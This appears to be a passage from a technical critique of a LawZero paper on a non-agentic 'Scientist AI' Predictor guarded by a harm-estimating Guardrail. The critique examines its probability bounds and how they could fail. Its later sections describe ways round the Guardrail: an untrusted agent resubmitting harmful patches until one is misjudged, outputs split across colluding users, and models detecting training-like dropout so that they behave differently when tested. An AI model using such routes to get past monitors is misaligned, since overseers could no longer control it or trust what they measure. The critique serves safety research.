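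The paper gives informal reasons to expect both R_shell and C_bad to be small. A Predictor in a given band can be wrong in a vast number of ways, and few of them keep a harmful plan going across many questions, which suggests that R_shell is small. Training contains no signal that points towards those few, so it could concentrate on them only if something it does respond to, such as gradient size, happened to reveal where they were. This suggests that C_bad is also small.

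Both reasons assume that training starts from a random initialization. If LawZero started with an existing language model, the initial Predictors might already have goals learned from human text, and the claim that dangerous ones are rare would need a new argument. The paper rules out starting this way for the Scientist AI, although it suggests fine-tuning a language model as an experiment. LawZero could still be tempted to use an existing model because training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview.

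### Which parts are proved

The paper calls a statement a "theorem" or "proposition" if it follows from the stated definitions and requirements, and a "claim" or "assumption" if it rests partly on judgement.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The honest posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Training yields a dangerous Predictor with probability at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
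| R_shell is small for realistic harms | Argued informally, with no proof for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued informally from consequence invariance |
| An honest Predictor behind the Guardrail stays within A_safe | Assumed, and for designers to check in each deployment |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Required of the developers, with no finished design |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to make honest answers harmful | Assumed |

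Readers who reject the argument about C_bad can rely instead on the paper's simpler result about unlimited training, which does not use C_bad. That result still assumes that an honest Predictor behind the Guardrail is safe enough.

To connect the honest posterior to the real world, the paper also assumes that the prior allows at least one correct model of the world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects to the same assumption in an earlier harm bound from Bengio's group. The note argues that checking that a system's models are adequate for an open-ended deployment amounts to solving the safety problem the bound was supposed to address.

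The 2026 inequality is less vulnerable to this objection because it defines danger by the honest posterior and holds even if every model is wrong. But the objection still applies to any claim that the actual harm will be low. Bengio and colleagues answer that their models can be computer programs of any length, which should be able to express any known scientific theory. This makes it plausible that a correct model is available, but doesn't show that the data will be enough to identify it.

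### How small rises add up

The limit on each answer does not by itself enforce the limit on the whole deployment. Suppose the Guardrail releases 1,000 answers, each raising the log-odds of H by 0.01, and these increases add. The total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability of H from one in a million to about 2.2%.

To keep 1,000 answers within an A_safe of 0.1, the designers could allow each answer a rise of only 0.0001. For a one-in-a-million risk, that is a change in probability of one in ten billion. The Predictor gives its probabilities as binary fractions of fixed length, so it would need at least 34 binary digits to express such a small difference. Its two estimates would also have to be consistent with each other to that precision, which would be hard for a neural network to achieve.

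Several outputs together can also raise the risk of harm by more than the sum of their separate effects. Half of a password is useless to a burglar, so releasing either half alone may not change the risk of a break-in, while releasing both could make one almost certain. The Predictor has no memory, so its estimate for the second half reflects the danger only if the surrounding code includes the earlier release in the question. The paper treats including that history as optional. If the two halves go to different users who are working together, even a complete history of each conversation would not be enough.

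Until someone works out how the rises combine in a given deployment, α is a rule of thumb, and the safety argument depends on the assumption that the honest posterior stays within A_safe.

### The mental-health example

The paper uses a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors might be. In this example, H is severe harm to a number of initially healthy users. To cause it, the chatbot would probably have to influence users gradually over a long period, during which the Guardrail would have to misjudge many of its replies as safe. The example assumes 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, and that one Predictor in 100 within a band would make any given error. If the errors are independent and all are necessary, the share of Predictors that make them all is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

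That figure is extremely sensitive to both conditions, as these calculations with the same error rate show.

| What the harm requires | How the errors are related | Share of Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 errors | Independent | 10^−20,000 |
| All 10,000 errors | All 100 errors for a user occur together, but users are independent | 10^−200 |
| All 10,000 errors | All occur together | 1 in 100 |
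| Any 200 errors | Independent | At most about 10^−17 |
| Any 100 errors | Independent | About 1 in 2 |

A single internal bias could make all the errors occur together. For example, a Predictor might mistake emotional dependence for friendship and so misjudge replies that encourage dependence, whoever the user is. If one Predictor in a million had this bias, and the bias were enough to cause the harm, at least one in a million Predictors would be dangerous, however many replies the harm required.

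The last row of the table is a problem even without a shared bias. An error rate of 1% produces about 100 errors in 10,000 replies by chance. If 100 errors were enough to cause H, an ordinary unreliable Predictor would be dangerous about half the time. The sparsity argument works only for harms that require many more errors than a typical Predictor in the same band makes.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual proportion of Predictors that are dangerous, so it already includes any dangerous Predictors that share a bias. This correctly defends the theorem, but the example is still not evidence of how large R_shell is.

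### Whether Appendix B answers the problem of shared bias

Appendix B replaces the single product with a separate bound for each band:

dangerous share after training ≤ exp(K_train + K_start + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous Predictors become rarer as d grows. The other terms work against safety. N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, K_start allows for a random start that happens to favour those patterns, and K_train allows for training that favours them. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train and ln N to grow with the number of errors that a harm requires, but they expect d to be far larger.

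The dΨ term can be calculated in the special case where a Predictor's errors can be represented as a vector with a fixed length and a random direction in d dimensions. Suppose that 1% of those dimensions matter for the harm, so that they account for 1% of the vector's squared length on average, and that a Predictor is dangerous if they account for 2% or more. The appendix's formula then gives these upper bounds on the share of Predictors that are dangerous.

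| Dimensions in which errors can vary | Dimensions that matter for the harm | Ceiling on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10^−85 |

The argument is very strong if errors can vary independently in very many directions, but worthless if they can vary in only a few. The number of possible questions is astronomical, but the model uses the same weights to answer all of them, so its errors on related questions tend to move together. This shared bias reduces the effective number of independent directions.

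Some directions are "flat", meaning that a Predictor can move a long way along them with little change in its loss. Appendix B acknowledges that if the errors that matter for the harm lie along those directions, dangerous Predictors may be common and the exponent can collapse. The appendix assumes the size of the exponent, so it shows where a shared bias would enter the calculation but not that such biases are rare.

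One shared error would disable the Guardrail completely. If a Predictor has not learned that its answers affect the world, it gives the same probability of H whether or not an answer goes out, so the Guardrail detects no increase and releases everything. Appendix B counts it as an advantage that an untrained Predictor can start with answers near 50%, since it then does not rate any harm as negligible. That would help a guardrail based on the level of risk, but the paper's Guardrail is based on the difference between two estimates, which is zero if both are 50%.

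A Predictor with this error would be dangerous only if its other answers were informative enough to cause harm. Training should correct the error, because questions about the specified harm must make up some minimum share of the training questions. But the penalty is small when the harm is rare. If an answer raises a risk from one in a million to one in a thousand but the Predictor's estimate stays at one in a million, its average log score falls by about 0.006 nats. If such questions are 1% of training, the error adds only 0.00006 nats to the overall loss. Accuracy and safety do reinforce each other here, as LawZero says, but only a Predictor with an extremely low loss would be sure to be free of the error.

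### The cost of a stricter limit

Lowering A_safe reduces the harm an acceptable Predictor can do, but it also makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which tends to raise R_shell and weaken the theorem. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off and leave the choice of A_safe to the designers.

A simple bound puts both sides of it in the same units. If training yields an acceptable Predictor, the risk of H is at most e^A_safe times the risk under silence. If training yields a dangerous one, H could be certain. Overall, therefore,

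risk of H ≤ e^A_safe × (risk if the system never answers) + C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose the risk under silence is one in a million and C_bad × R_shell is one in a thousand. Lowering A_safe from 1 to 0.1 cuts the first term from 2.7 to 1.1 in a million, but the total stays at about one in a thousand, and the other term may increase. A strict limit is worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous Predictor is already about as small as the risk the designers are trying to control.

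A_safe also stops being useful below a certain point. Even honest answers may slightly raise the risk of H, because people can misuse them. If A_safe is lower than that increase, the honest posterior itself counts as dangerous, and so do most Predictors close to it. More training would then make a dangerous result more likely.

### Searching for dangerous Predictors

The paper proposes a test that could disprove its argument. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, sort them and the untrained networks by loss, and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous networks, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search could miss some, so finding none would not confirm it. Bengio and colleagues say that supporting the claim also requires structural arguments or carefully calibrated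 sampling.

Sampling is hard because R_shell refers to random networks with a given loss. Researchers cannot estimate the dangerous share in the low-loss bands by drawing networks at random, because no realistic number of draws would produce one as accurate as a trained network. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are. Evidence from trained networks is easier to interpret, because if dangerous Predictors are common among them, C_bad × R_shell cannot be small, whichever factor is responsible.

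Appendix B adds a test of C_bad. Within a band, researchers would check whether features that influence training, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, correlate with how dangerous a Predictor is. If they do, training could be steering towards dangerous Predictors by accident.

All these tests require someone to label Predictors as dangerous, and the label depends on the honest posterior. Exact tests are therefore limited to artificial worlds where researchers can compute that posterior, such as the random walk. They could train thousands of small networks and count how many push the number past a forbidden value despite a Guardrail. They could also measure how strongly a single network's errors are correlated across questions, which would give direct evidence about the problem of shared bias.

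Nobody appears to have published such a test yet. An experiment on LawZero's research page points to a related weakness: language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had masked some of their internal activations or added random noise to them. Masking resembles dropout, which developers normally use only during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training. The theorem treats a Predictor as one fixed function with one loss. A network that behaved differently when dropout was off would in effect be two functions, and the loss measured in training would describe only one of them.

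### Capability without goal-directedness

A bound on harm would matter little if a system without goals could not do useful work. Appendix C.1 discusses the objection that a competitive AI system has to actively run experiments, look things up and adapt. Developers usually build these abilities with loops that resemble planning. If only agents can do these things, a non-agentic Predictor would lose out to them.

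Bengio and colleagues reply that the complete system can be active while the Predictor is not. People, or ordinary code that people can audit, would decide when to search a database or run a simulation. Any new documents would be contextualized, and the Predictor would then receive the result as part of its next question. The purpose of using tools must be to make the current answer more accurate, and any trained component that chooses the tools must also be judged on accuracy. The Predictor must not be trained on the effects its tool calls have in the world, because that would restore the pressure that the design is supposed to remove.

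This answer is reasonable for research tasks, where the goal is a better prediction. It is less complete for tasks such as running a business, where someone has to choose actions for their results. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that the surrounding system could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and choose on that basis. He said that similar mathematics should give such an agent the same guarantees. The July paper leaves such agents to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger architecture that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

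Agents also weaken the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. The argument assumes that a harmful plan would get through only if the Predictor's errors coincided by chance, but an agent can search for a plan on which they do. Suppose an untrusted AI system is trying to install a harmful software patch, and the Guardrail wrongly approves one version in 1,000. If the system submits 1,000 versions and the errors are independent, at least one gets through 63% of the time. This can happen even if the Predictor has no goal and its errors follow no pattern. The paper excludes adversarial questions from its theorem, although LawZero wants the Guardrail to watch untrusted agents.
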